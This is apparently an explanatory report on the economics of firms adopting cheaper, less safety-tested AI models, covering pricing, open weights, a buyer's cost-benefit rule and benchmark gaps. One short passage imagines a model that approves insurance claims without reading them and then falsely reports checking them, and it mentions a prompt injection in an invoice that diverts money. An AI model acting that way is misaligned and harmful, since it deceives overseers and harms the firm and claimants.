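# Why firms adopt AI models with less safety testing, and what limits it

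## How companies buy AI models and what they can know about them

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to write, answer questions, produce code and, increasingly, carry out tasks with other software. Training a competitive one takes computers, data and expertise that few firms have, so most businesses that use one rent it. They can compare models by price, speed and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They have much less information about how a model will behave once it handles their customers, files or money. Some developers test for that at length before a release and publish the results, but models from developers that publish little may still be cheaper and about as capable.

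### The supply chain

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe a chain of sellers. It starts with developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the models. Next come inference providers, which run models ("inference") on their own computers and sell access to them. They include the big clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and specialists such as Together AI, Cerebras and Groq. Model gateways sit between the providers and their customers and give access to many models through one interface. OpenRouter, the leading gateway, can send each request to whichever provider is cheapest or fastest at that moment, and charges 5.5% on the credits customers buy. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion in August 2026, according to Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*.

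Application makers build products on AI models, such as coding assistants and customer-service agents, and sell them to business customers. A business customer can also rent a model directly from its developer through an API, which lets the firm's own software send requests to the model and receive answers. A firm that buys a finished application usually leaves the choice of model to the application maker and may not know which model handles a given request.

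The roles overlap a good deal. Google both trains and hosts models. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor, which makes a coding application. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of models on sale rose from 253 in January 2025 to 651 in December, while the number of inference providers rose from 27 to 90. Some models were available from more than 20 providers at once.

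Providers sell the same model in variants with labels such as "Turbo" or "FP8" (FP8 stores the model's numbers at lower precision, which saves memory). A safety test of the developer's original model gives some evidence about a compressed variant on another company's computers, but weaker evidence than a test of that variant would. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of inference services, includes a service only if it has a stable identifier for the exact variant.

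### Tokens and what they cost

Sellers charge by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word, and quote prices per million tokens. Most charge more for the tokens the model writes (output) than for those the customer sends (input), because the model has to produce output one token at a time. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. Text that a firm sends repeatedly, such as standing instructions, costs less because the provider can store it and skip processing it again.

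Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page, for instance, lists prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for the company's smallest current model, when a prompt is no longer than 100,000 tokens. At those rates, a firm pays $1,500 to condense a million 10,000-token reports into 1,000 tokens each. When OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to paying customers in June 2020, it charged $60 per million input tokens, 600 times the Haiku 5.5 rate. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, found that prices across the market now vary by a factor of roughly 10,000.

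Prices are also easy to look up. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) gives list prices, as of a stated date, for each platform that sells the company's models, but no comparable document exists for how models behave.

### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it writes for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download, use and modify for free. Developers of these models seldom release the training data, and some licenses restrict commercial use. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access directly or through partners. Anthropic, for example, sells Haiku 5.5 itself and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

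Any provider can host an open-weight model, so several compete to sell the same model and push its price down. The developer of a closed model controls who may sell it, and Demirer and colleagues find that prices for closed models tend to be higher and steadier.

Releasing a model's weights changes who can alter the model and who has to protect it. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It warned in the documentation that attackers could retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests, and that the company could then neither add protections nor withdraw access. OpenAI also wrote that firms running the models themselves will in some cases have to add their own safeguards to match those built into its service.

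### Four properties that buyers merge

Calling a model "safe" can mean at least four things, and evidence about one of them is little help in judging the others. Suppose an insurer uses a model to read claims, answer claimants and approve small payments.

Its *alignment properties* concern whether the model pursues what its developer and user intend, including when no one is monitoring it or when the task puts it under pressure. For example, a misaligned model might try to clear a queue of claims by approving them without opening the attached documents, then report that it had checked them.

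*Safeguards against misuse* are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. They fail if a claimant persuades the assistant to explain how to stage a convincing accident. Developers put a lot of work into these safeguards. Before the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals for all kinds of requests. These searches don't directly test whether the model reports its own work honestly.

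*Security against attackers* means preventing outsiders from taking over the system. For example, someone might hide an instruction in an uploaded invoice, and the model might follow it and send money from the insurer's account. Much of this security depends on the insurer, which decides what the model may do without a human's approval.

*Data protection* covers where the claim files go, who stores them and for how long, which depends mostly on who runs the model. An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, cut off from outside services, sends no files to the developer, whichever country the developer is in. If it rents the same model from an inference provider, the files go to that provider. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, argues that running a model in-house makes AI viable in healthcare, law and finance, where sending data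 to an outside service is often impossible. Falconer works for a data-software vendor, but the point about control over data is sound. However, a firm can solve this problem completely and think it has dealt with safety when it has learned nothing about how the model behaves.

Good documentation covers at least some aspects of safety separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, is the developer's report on its tests of the model. It has separate assessments of safeguards, behavior during autonomous work, alignment, and potential to help with dangerous weapons.

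### What a buyer can see, and what "less-scrutinized" means

A firm choosing a model on OpenRouter finds a page for each one. Demirer and colleagues, who collected these pages for their data, describe fields for price, response speed, uptime, data retention and the applications that use the model most, but do not mention safety tests.

Benchmark scores are public too, though Meinhardt and colleagues caution that they often come from the developers themselves. The US government's testing center, CAISI, found that many leading models performed differently in its tests than in their developers' results. Capability scores also don't measure safety. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and concluded that scores can rise while the alignment properties behind them remain uncertain. They found no single broad safety protocol that testers apply consistently across the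 leading models, so even a careful buyer may be unable to compare two models' system cards. They add that a system card is authoritative on what the developer set out to test, but is not independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

A *less-scrutinized model* is one that has had little published or independent safety testing, whatever its true quality. Testing is published if the developer has released its methods and results, and independent if the tester neither built nor sells the model. Tests that a developer keeps private do not count, because a buyer cannot rely on them. The label describes the evidence available at a given date, so it can stop applying when somebody publishes more test results. Scrutiny also varies in degree and across properties, so a model may have had thorough testing of its safeguards but hardly any of its alignment properties.

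A model's price is a poor guide to how thoroughly it was tested for safety or how well it behaves. Haiku 5.5 is among the cheaper models on the market, and Anthropic says that it tested the model extensively and reports the safety results in a system card. In an automated alignment assessment, Anthropic measured a lower rate of misaligned behavior in Haiku 4.5, the predecessor of Haiku 5.5, than in the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic made this measurement itself, but has published it.

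From a buyer's point of view, Grok 4 was a less-scrutinized model at a premium price when it went on sale in July 2025. Its developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic was charging for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had published a system card for Sonnet 4 at launch, but xAI had published none for Grok 4. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not public. xAI published a model card, a shorter document of the same kind, in August.

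Openness is also a poor guide to how much safety testing a model has had. The weights of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are free to download, yet the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company retrained the larger model as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach a "High" level of biological, chemical or hacking capability. It did not reach that level, and The Decoder reported that outside experts reviewed the results.

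### The buyer's rule

Some firms already weigh the move to a cheaper model explicitly. Fitz Nowlan, who is responsible for AI at the software company SmartBear, told Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that the firm would start sending some requests to an open-weight model if the cost-benefit came out in its favor. A simple version of that calculation is to switch if

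**S − V − K − b·p·H > 0**

where, for one year:

- S is the saving on the AI bill.
- V is the value of lost quality, such as extra corrections by staff or worse answers to customers.
- K is the switching cost, including retesting, spread over the years the firm expects to use the new model.
- p is the extra probability of a serious failure, compared with the model the firm uses now. It can be zero, or negative if the cheaper model is the safer one.
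- H is the harm such a failure would do, to everyone.
- b is the borne share, the fraction of that harm that falls on the firm itself through damages, repairs or lost business.

In an invented example, a firm spends $1 million a year on a closed model. (US firms expect to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI this year (Atlanta Fed, 2026), so a firm spending at that rate would have about 480 employees.) A less-scrutinized model would save it $800,000 a year. The firm estimates annual costs of $150,000 from lower quality and $200,000 from switching, which would take $600,000 of work spread over three years. The new model adds a 0.5% chance each year of a failure that would do $100 million of harm, of which the firm would bear 20%.

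| Per year | b = 20% | b = 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving (S) | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Lost quality (V) | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| Switching cost (K) | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Firm's share of expected harm (b·p·H) | −$100,000 | −$500,000 |
| Result for the firm | **$350,000** | **−$50,000** |

The expected harm is $500,000 a year in both columns. If the firm bears 20% of it, customers and strangers bear the other $400,000, and the firm switches because it comes out $350,000 ahead. If the firm had to bear all of the harm, switching would lose it $50,000, so it would not switch. The firm gains from switching only if it bears less than 90% of the harm.

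All this assumes that the firm knows p. In practice it acts on its estimate of p, and it has little evidence for estimating the risk of a less-scrutinized model. Suppose the firm bears all the harm but thinks the extra risk is 0.1% instead of 0.5%. It then expects to pay $100,000 and switches, just as it would if it knew the true risk but bore only a fifth of the harm. Conversely, if a firm with a 20% share believes p is 2.5% when the new model is actually no riskier than the old one, it turns down a gain of $450,000 a year. Firms are slow to discover either mistake from experience, because even at a true risk of 0.5% a year, there is a 95% chance that ten years pass without a failure.

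The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million, which is wrong for a firm that the larger loss would bankrupt. It also treats the switch as all or nothing, when a firm like SmartBear can move one kind of task at a time. But it does separate the factors in the decision, and later sections each change one term. S depends on prices, V on the demands of the task, and K on the work of moving. Testing and certification affect the p that firms believe, liability and insurance affect b, and procurement rules can reduce S by making a firm lose contracts if it picks the wrong model.

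## How large the price gap is and where it comes from

In December 2025, an open-weight model cost on average about 90% less per token than a closed model with the same benchmark score. Demirer and colleagues estimated this from 152 models on OpenRouter, using each model's price per million input tokens and its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Their regressions put the discount between 85% and 91%, depending on which other model properties they held fixed. Prices still varied widely among models with similar scores. At almost any given score, the most expensive models cost up to 100 times as much as the cheapest.

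*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) also uses OpenRouter data but gives more weight to the models customers used most. It finds that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, which makes open models about 84% cheaper. The two calculations are rather different but give similar answers. However, OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for rented models, its customers are mostly startups, and the prices exclude any discounts large firms negotiate.

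Neither study sorted models by how much safety testing they had had, so neither figure is the discount on a less-scrutinized model.

### Prices in late 2026

The gap has changed since those studies because the big closed developers cut their prices and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, raised its own. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price 20% below the previous version's. OpenAI publishes its prices in a rate card for enterprise customers. The DeepSeek prices below took effect in August 2026. The price for Kimi K3, developed by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from the *Kimi K3* page of Doubleword, an outside host.

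| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | $50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Closed | $40.00 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, hosted by Doubleword) | Open | $15.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $3.96 peak, $1.98 off-peak |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Open | $1.32 peak, $0.66 off-peak |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Closed | $0.50 |
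| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | $0.50 |

These models differ in ability, so the table can't replace Demirer and colleagues' estimate. But it shows that a firm looking for cheap tokens will no longer necessarily end up with an open-weight model. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a third less than Kimi K3, and the smallest OpenAI and Anthropic models cost less than V4-Flash, even at DeepSeek's off-peak prices.

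The investor Tunguz found signs of a narrower gap in July 2026, before DeepSeek raised its prices. Tunguz assumed nine input tokens for every output token and calculated that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. Tunguz did not match models by score, and GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model.

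### Why open-weight models cost less

The price of a closed model has to cover the computers that run it and help pay for training, research and the developer's profit. A company that hosts an open-weight model gets the weights for free, so it mainly pays for computers, and competition from other hosts tends to keep its price near that cost.

On OpenRouter in late 2025, at least ten providers offered each of 14 open-weight models, while most closed models had a single seller. Weighted by use, 10.5% of open-weight model prices changed in a given week, compared with 0.9% of closed model prices, according to Demirer and colleagues. But another 137 open-weight models had only one host, and hosts often charged very different prices for identical weights. Faster hosts tended to charge more, but Demirer and colleagues still found the spread surprisingly large.

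A developer that gives its weights away still has to pay for training. It may cover that cost from its own hosted service, other products or investors' money, and it may also sell access below cost to win customers. DeepSeek's price increase is some indirect evidence of such a subsidy. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that the company more than quadrupled its peak-hour prices while it was raising money and preparing to go public. A shortage of computers would explain charging more at busy times, but the off-peak price of V4-Flash also more than doubled, from $0.28 to $0.66 per million output tokens, so the old price was probably too low to last. It is unclear whether the old price was below the cost of running the model.

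DeepSeek published the new prices three days before they took effect. Whatever the reason for the change, a firm that had justified a switch by the old price would have had to recalculate the saving (S in the buyer's rule), although it could have looked for another host because the weights were open.

Better engineering lowers the cost of the computing itself. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, some of them grouped into 896 blocks called experts, but only 16 experts are active for each token, according to SemiAnalysis. The hardware therefore does far less work than it would if it ran the whole model for every token. Moonshot also stores the weights at low precision.

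Developers of closed models also cut costs through engineering. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits efficiency gains, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Engineering explains why prices fall everywhere better than it explains why closed models cost more at the same score.

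Developers can also save on training through distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers to a large number of prompts and training a new model to give similar ones. They still pay for the new model's training run but avoid some of the research behind the original. This makes it cheaper to produce weights and give them away. It has less effect on what companies that host the weights charge, since they weren't paying for training anyway. Buyers can't rely on the original's safety tests, because the imitation is a different model.

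In one version of their regression, Demirer and colleagues compare open-weight and closed models from the same developer, and the open-weight models are still about 87% cheaper. If the discount came mainly from developers having better engineers, more generous investors or copying more, most of it should have disappeared in this comparison. Free weights and competition between hosts are therefore more likely to be the main causes. The estimate is only suggestive, because it depends on the few developers that sell both kinds of model.

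### What safety testing adds to the price

A developer that skips safety testing saves money, which could explain part of the price gap. The regression has no variable for testing, so it can't show how large that part is.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the price gap from safety testing is small for a widely used model, because the developer does most of the testing before release and spreads the cost over every token it later sells. At an assumed $2 an hour, the 700,000 chip-hours that OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost $1.4 million. Demirer and colleagues cite a figure of 100 trillion tokens for one Microsoft service in a single quarter of 2025. Spread over that many tokens, the search would add 1.4 cents per million, compared with the $20 that OpenAI charges per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol.

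The full cost of testing is higher because it also includes staff, outside testers and delayed releases. If it came to 20 times the cost of the jailbreak search, it would add 28 cents per million tokens. That is 1.4% of the output price of GPT-5.6 Sol but more than half the output price of GPT-6 Luna. So testing could be a burden for a developer that sells very cheap models or few tokens, although Anthropic publishes safety results even for Haiku 5.5.

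Some safeguards run on every request, so their cost grows with use. Anthropic monitors the use of its Fable models for safety and sends many flagged questions about biology or cybersecurity to less capable models. OpenAI's rate card lists automatic safety checks in its coding tool as free for customers who sign in with a ChatGPT account. The companies have to cover these costs through their general prices, where buyers can't see them.

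### From price per token to cost per finished task

Two models can use very different numbers of tokens to finish the same work, so a firm's cost depends on more than the price per token. A model that writes longer reasoning uses more output tokens. OpenAI notes that a higher reasoning setting can raise the total cost even though the price per token stays the same. Models also divide text into tokens differently. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may need up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones for the same text, so the same document can cost up to 35% more to process at an unchanged price per token.

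Failed attempts cost money as well. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) calculates the cost of a completed task as the token bill for one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected number is 1/q. That formula leaves out the cost of checking whether an attempt succeeded. With it, the calculation becomes:

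**cost per finished task = (t + r) / q**

where t is the token cost of one attempt and r is the cost of checking it.

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time. The tokens for a finished task cost $0.20 on average with the cheap model and $1.25 with the expensive one. If an employee also has to spend $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the total rises to $10.20 with the cheap model but only $7.50 with the expensive one. Cheap models save the most where software can check the result, as it often can with code.

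Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices, its best model, V3.1, cost more to use than one US model in an early US government comparison. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that the US model cost 35% less on average to reach similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The Commerce Department presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance in AI. The result concerns a single US model, so it doesn't mean that US models in general were cheaper, and all the models compared are now old. But it is a good reason not to assume that the 90% discount per token saves 90% on any particular job.

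Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, got the opposite result with newer models. It trained Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 further on legal work and compared it with Anthropic's Opus on 100 tasks. In the figures Tunguz quotes, the Kimi model passed 15% of the tasks in full at a cost of $84, and Opus passed 14% at a cost of $954, or $5.60 and $68 per passed task. One task in 100 is too small a difference to show that either model was better, but the cost difference is large. Harvey also had to pay for the extra training, which makes sense only for a firm with enough similar work. Both models failed most tasks by this strict standard, so a law firm would still have to pay someone to find and fix the failures.

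OpenAI makes a similar case for GPT-6 Astra, one of its more expensive models at $10 per million input tokens. It says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries, and that this lowers the cost per task. A buyer can test that claim by running Astra and a cheaper model on its own work and dividing each model's total bill by the number of usable results.

### Why cost became pressing in 2026

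Firms increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a job in many steps. An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because the model rereads the instructions and the results of all earlier steps before each new step.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens. The final record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model reads 2.55 million tokens in total because it rereads the record at every step. At Fable 5.2's standard input price, that reading would cost $20.40, while reading a single 2,000-token question would cost less than two cents. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can also coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each doing part of a job.

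Discounts for stored text reduce these costs a lot and can also narrow the price gap between models. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens of stored text for Fable 5.2, while Doubleword charges $0.30 for Kimi K3, even though its list prices are much lower. If the agent in the example writes a quarter of the record itself, the run costs about $2.30 with Fable 5.2 and $1.40 with Kimi K3, excluding any fee for storing text. Fable's list prices are 2.7 times as high, but the run costs only 1.6 times as much.

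AI bills can become very large for the heaviest users. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks what its US business customers spend on AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that in the top 1% of firms by AI spending, the median was about $8,000 per employee in July 2026 alone, or $96,000 a year at that rate. The median firm overall spent $11.95 per employee that month. But Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1% account for about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, so the choices of a few heavy users have a large effect on the market.

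Agents also make it easier to overrun a budget. The number of steps an agent takes depends on how the work goes, so a firm can't calculate the cost of a job in advance from the price list and the length of a document. Ramp concluded from its July data that businesses were hitting their limit on AI spending.

Some firms responded by making a cheaper model the default for the whole company, so employees have to choose the expensive one themselves. These firms told Ramp that the standard models were still very good and cost less. The share of tokens going to frontier models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September. The average price that firms paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68, because of both price cuts and a shift to cheaper models.

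Most of the extra volume went to cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and the Sonnet series. Ramp says that open-weight and Chinese models did not drive the trend. Firms were therefore keen to save money, but they could do much of that without changing developer.

### Evidence of a price ceiling

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the most capable model on the market when it came out in June 2026, and one of the most expensive. A month later, it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Those shares imply that Fable cost about twice as much per token as Anthropic's other models did on average. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost roughly half as much as Fable and made up 25% of OpenAI tokens. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian concluded that Fable had revealed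 a new upper limit on what businesses would pay, at about $10 per million tokens. Because the sample leaned toward technology firms, Kharazian thought use elsewhere was probably even lower.

Price is a plausible reason for the low share. Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* reports that firms spent far more on the older Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold at half the price. Anthropic later lowered the price of its Fable line. But there are other explanations. The US government had briefly blocked the release, and a month is a short time for a large firm to test and approve a model. Anthropic also aims its Fable models at the hardest work and now recommends Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most other tasks, so the small share of tokens may be partly intentional.

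Data retention is another possible reason, although Ramp's analysis does not mention it. By November 2026, Anthropic's default terms for Fable models required it to keep customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Eligible customers could still use Fable 5.2 without retention, and Anthropic was preparing a system that would run the monitoring on data stored by the customer. If similar terms applied in July, this safety measure may have led some firms with strict confidentiality rules to choose other models regardless of price.

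### How strongly buyers respond to price

Price elasticity measures how much demand changes when a price changes. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at −1.11, which means a 1% price cut goes with about 1.1% more tokens. At −1, extra use would offset the price cut, leaving spending unchanged. At −1.11, a 10% cut raises use by about 12% and spending by about 1%.

The estimate comes from comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model. If one host cuts its price and another doesn't, the weights are still identical, so a change in the hosts' relative use probably reflects the price. The estimate uses 32,539 daily observations and adjusts for lasting differences between hosts. Its margin of error still runs from roughly −0.7 to −1.5, so the true figure could easily be below one in absolute value.

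A host that raises its price by 10% loses only about 10% of its tokens, which is a weak response given that customers could get the same model elsewhere through the same interface. Some of that response may be automatic, because OpenRouter's software takes price into account when it picks a host. The estimate does not directly measure how many firms would switch from a closed model to a cheaper open-weight one, which is a bigger change and takes more work.

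It also doesn't show how total AI use responds to a general fall in prices. When one host gets cheaper, some of its new customers come from other hosts, so demand across the whole market must respond less than demand for a single host. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run. OpenAI argues that cheaper AI makes more work worth doing, which leads to wider use and more investment. That may well be right over several years, and Demirer and colleagues accept that firms take time to find new uses. Ramp found that volume grew over a few months in 2026, but perhaps not by enough to make up for lower prices. Spending per employee in the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, though some of the fall may have been due to engineers taking summer holidays.

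## When a cheaper model is good enough

A firm that needs renewal dates copied out of 10,000 leases has little use for a model that can also do graduate-level physics. This is an example of threshold demand, where extra ability is worth very little to the buyer once a model does the job well enough, and the buyer chooses on price.

The accuracy threshold depends on how much each mistake costs. Suppose an expensive model reads 99.7% of 10,000 leases correctly, a cheaper one would save $2,000 on the batch, and each mistake costs $20 to find and fix. If the cheaper model is right 99.5% of the time, it makes 20 more mistakes, which cost $400, so the firm should use it. If it is right only 95% of the time, it makes 470 more, which cost $9,400, more than the firm saves. The threshold is 98.7%, where the extra mistakes cost as much as the firm saves. If each mistake costs $2,000 instead, because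 a tenant loses a lease, the threshold rises to 99.69%. In the buyer's rule, V (the value of lost quality) is close to zero for a model well above the threshold and grows quickly below it.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects most business use of open models to work this way. A firm finds a model that does a particular task well enough and keeps it, because setting up another one is expensive. He makes an exception for coding agents, whose users "will always pay more for the best" because better models visibly increase what they get done. He said this early in 2026, before Ramp found that little of businesses' spending went to Fable 5, so even these buyers may have a limit.

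### Sending each task to a different model

A firm can route each task to the cheapest model that does it well enough. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* lists routine coding, summarization, data extraction and customer service as work that businesses can give to cheaper models while keeping expensive ones for their hardest problems. An investor told Axios that open-source models would eventually handle 95% of enterprise queries.

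Even if that forecast is right, 95% of queries could account for a much smaller share of the bill. Suppose each of the other 5% is an agent job that uses 50 times as many tokens as a simple query. Those jobs would then use 72% of all tokens, and moving the simple queries to a model at a tenth of the price would cut the bill by only about 25%.

Firms tend to move narrow, repetitive and easily checked work to cheaper models first. They can test a model on a few hundred past examples, and there is enough of this work to justify the effort. Harvey, a legal-software company, describes one such case in its *Tenet Research Preview*. It retrained the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to fill in tables of facts from up to 10,000 documents at a time. Harvey says the retrained model beat the strongest models it compared by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citation quality, at about a tenth of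 the cost per table cell.

At the other extreme, some work is too hard for any current model to do well enough. In Harvey's tests of due diligence for company mergers, a single task can involve 80 million tokens of documents, and no off-the-shelf model met more than 43.8% of the grading criteria. Harvey got a retrained GLM-5.2 up to 60.1% by letting it delegate parts of the search to other agents, but a lawyer would still have to redo much of the work.

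### How far open models lag

How much work firms can move to cheaper models also depends on how far those models trail the best ones. Researchers usually express this lag in months, by finding when a closed model first reached a new open-weight model's score. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the team that runs one of them, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 beat several of its scores 4.3 months later. Like the price comparisons, these estimates classify models by openness rather than by how much safety testing they have had.

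Nagle and Yue found in November 2025 that the best open models caught up with closed models on benchmarks within three to six months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. It said the gap in scores was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The US testing center CAISI has found somewhat longer lags. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. But yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index and found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which was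 only 3.4 months older. The choice of tests therefore nearly doubles the measured lag for the same model.

The most recent estimates cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability for GLM-5.3, as of October 2026. It also gives a lag of about seven months in judging photos of furniture assembly, as of September. In the summer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The two organizations use different tests, so these figures don't show whether the lag grew or shrank over the autumn.

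A six-month lag often matters less to a firm that needs only a certain level of ability than to one that needs the best model available. A firm that was happy with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 could get roughly the same general ability from GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A firm that needed the best model in June faced a much larger gap, because the closed developers had released better models by then. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

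### What "parity" leaves out

The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models on some of CAISI's tests but fell short on others, though sellers and commentators often say that open models have reached parity. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
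| OTIS AIME 2025 (high school mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench (building software attacks) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 is about as good as the leading models on the science and mathematics tests, but it scores 19 to 38 points lower on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

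One reason for the difference is that the easier tests can hardly separate models once they all score above 90%, however much they differ on harder work. ExploitBench is also public, but it is hard, and GLM-5.2 is far behind on it.

The other reason is that developers can train on published questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises scores faster than ability. CAISI's table can't prove that this happened with GLM-5.2, because PortBench also tests a different skill from the public benchmarks. In the 17-benchmark analysis, which is better evidence, open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

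That comparison may overstate the gap between open and closed models. To keep private questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. Some of the "private" tests are only partly private, and OpenAI had access to one of them, which may make the closed models look better than they are. The analysts suspect that the gap on real work is even larger, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that appear in benchmarks, but they call this speculation.

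Small differences in average quality can also become large when a job has to be right in every detail. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark grades the legal documents a model produces on about 50 criteria per task, and the model passes a task only if it meets all of them. A model that met each of 50 criteria independently 96% of the time would pass 13% of tasks (0.96 to the 50th power), while one that met each 98% of the time would pass 36%. The second model would pass almost three times as many tasks, though its average score would be only two percentage points higher.

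Closed models do not always do better on real work tasks. Moonshot AI cites an evaluation by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which its open-weight Kimi K3 passed 26.7% of LAB tasks and Claude Fable 5 passed 14.2%. However, Fireworks AI's *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* gives Kimi K3 only 10.8% on the same benchmark, based on results from another tester, Vals. The two testers ran the model with different software and graded its work differently. A firm therefore can't assume that a published ranking will hold in its own system, even if the benchmark closely resembles its work.

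### Thomson Reuters moves document review off Claude

Thomson Reuters sells legal and tax information. Its assistant for lawyers, CoCounsel Legal, relies mostly on Anthropic's Claude. In August 2026 the company announced that one feature, Tabular Analysis, which reviews documents, would run on its own model, Thomson. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that this work previously ran on Claude.

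Thomson Reuters built its model on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The company's announcement (Thomson Reuters, 2026) mentioned only "a strong open-source foundation", but its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, named Qwen in an interview, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. Hron gave cost as one of the main reasons for the project. *Thomson*, the model's technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, puts the total development cost at about $40 million and the final training run at under $450,000.

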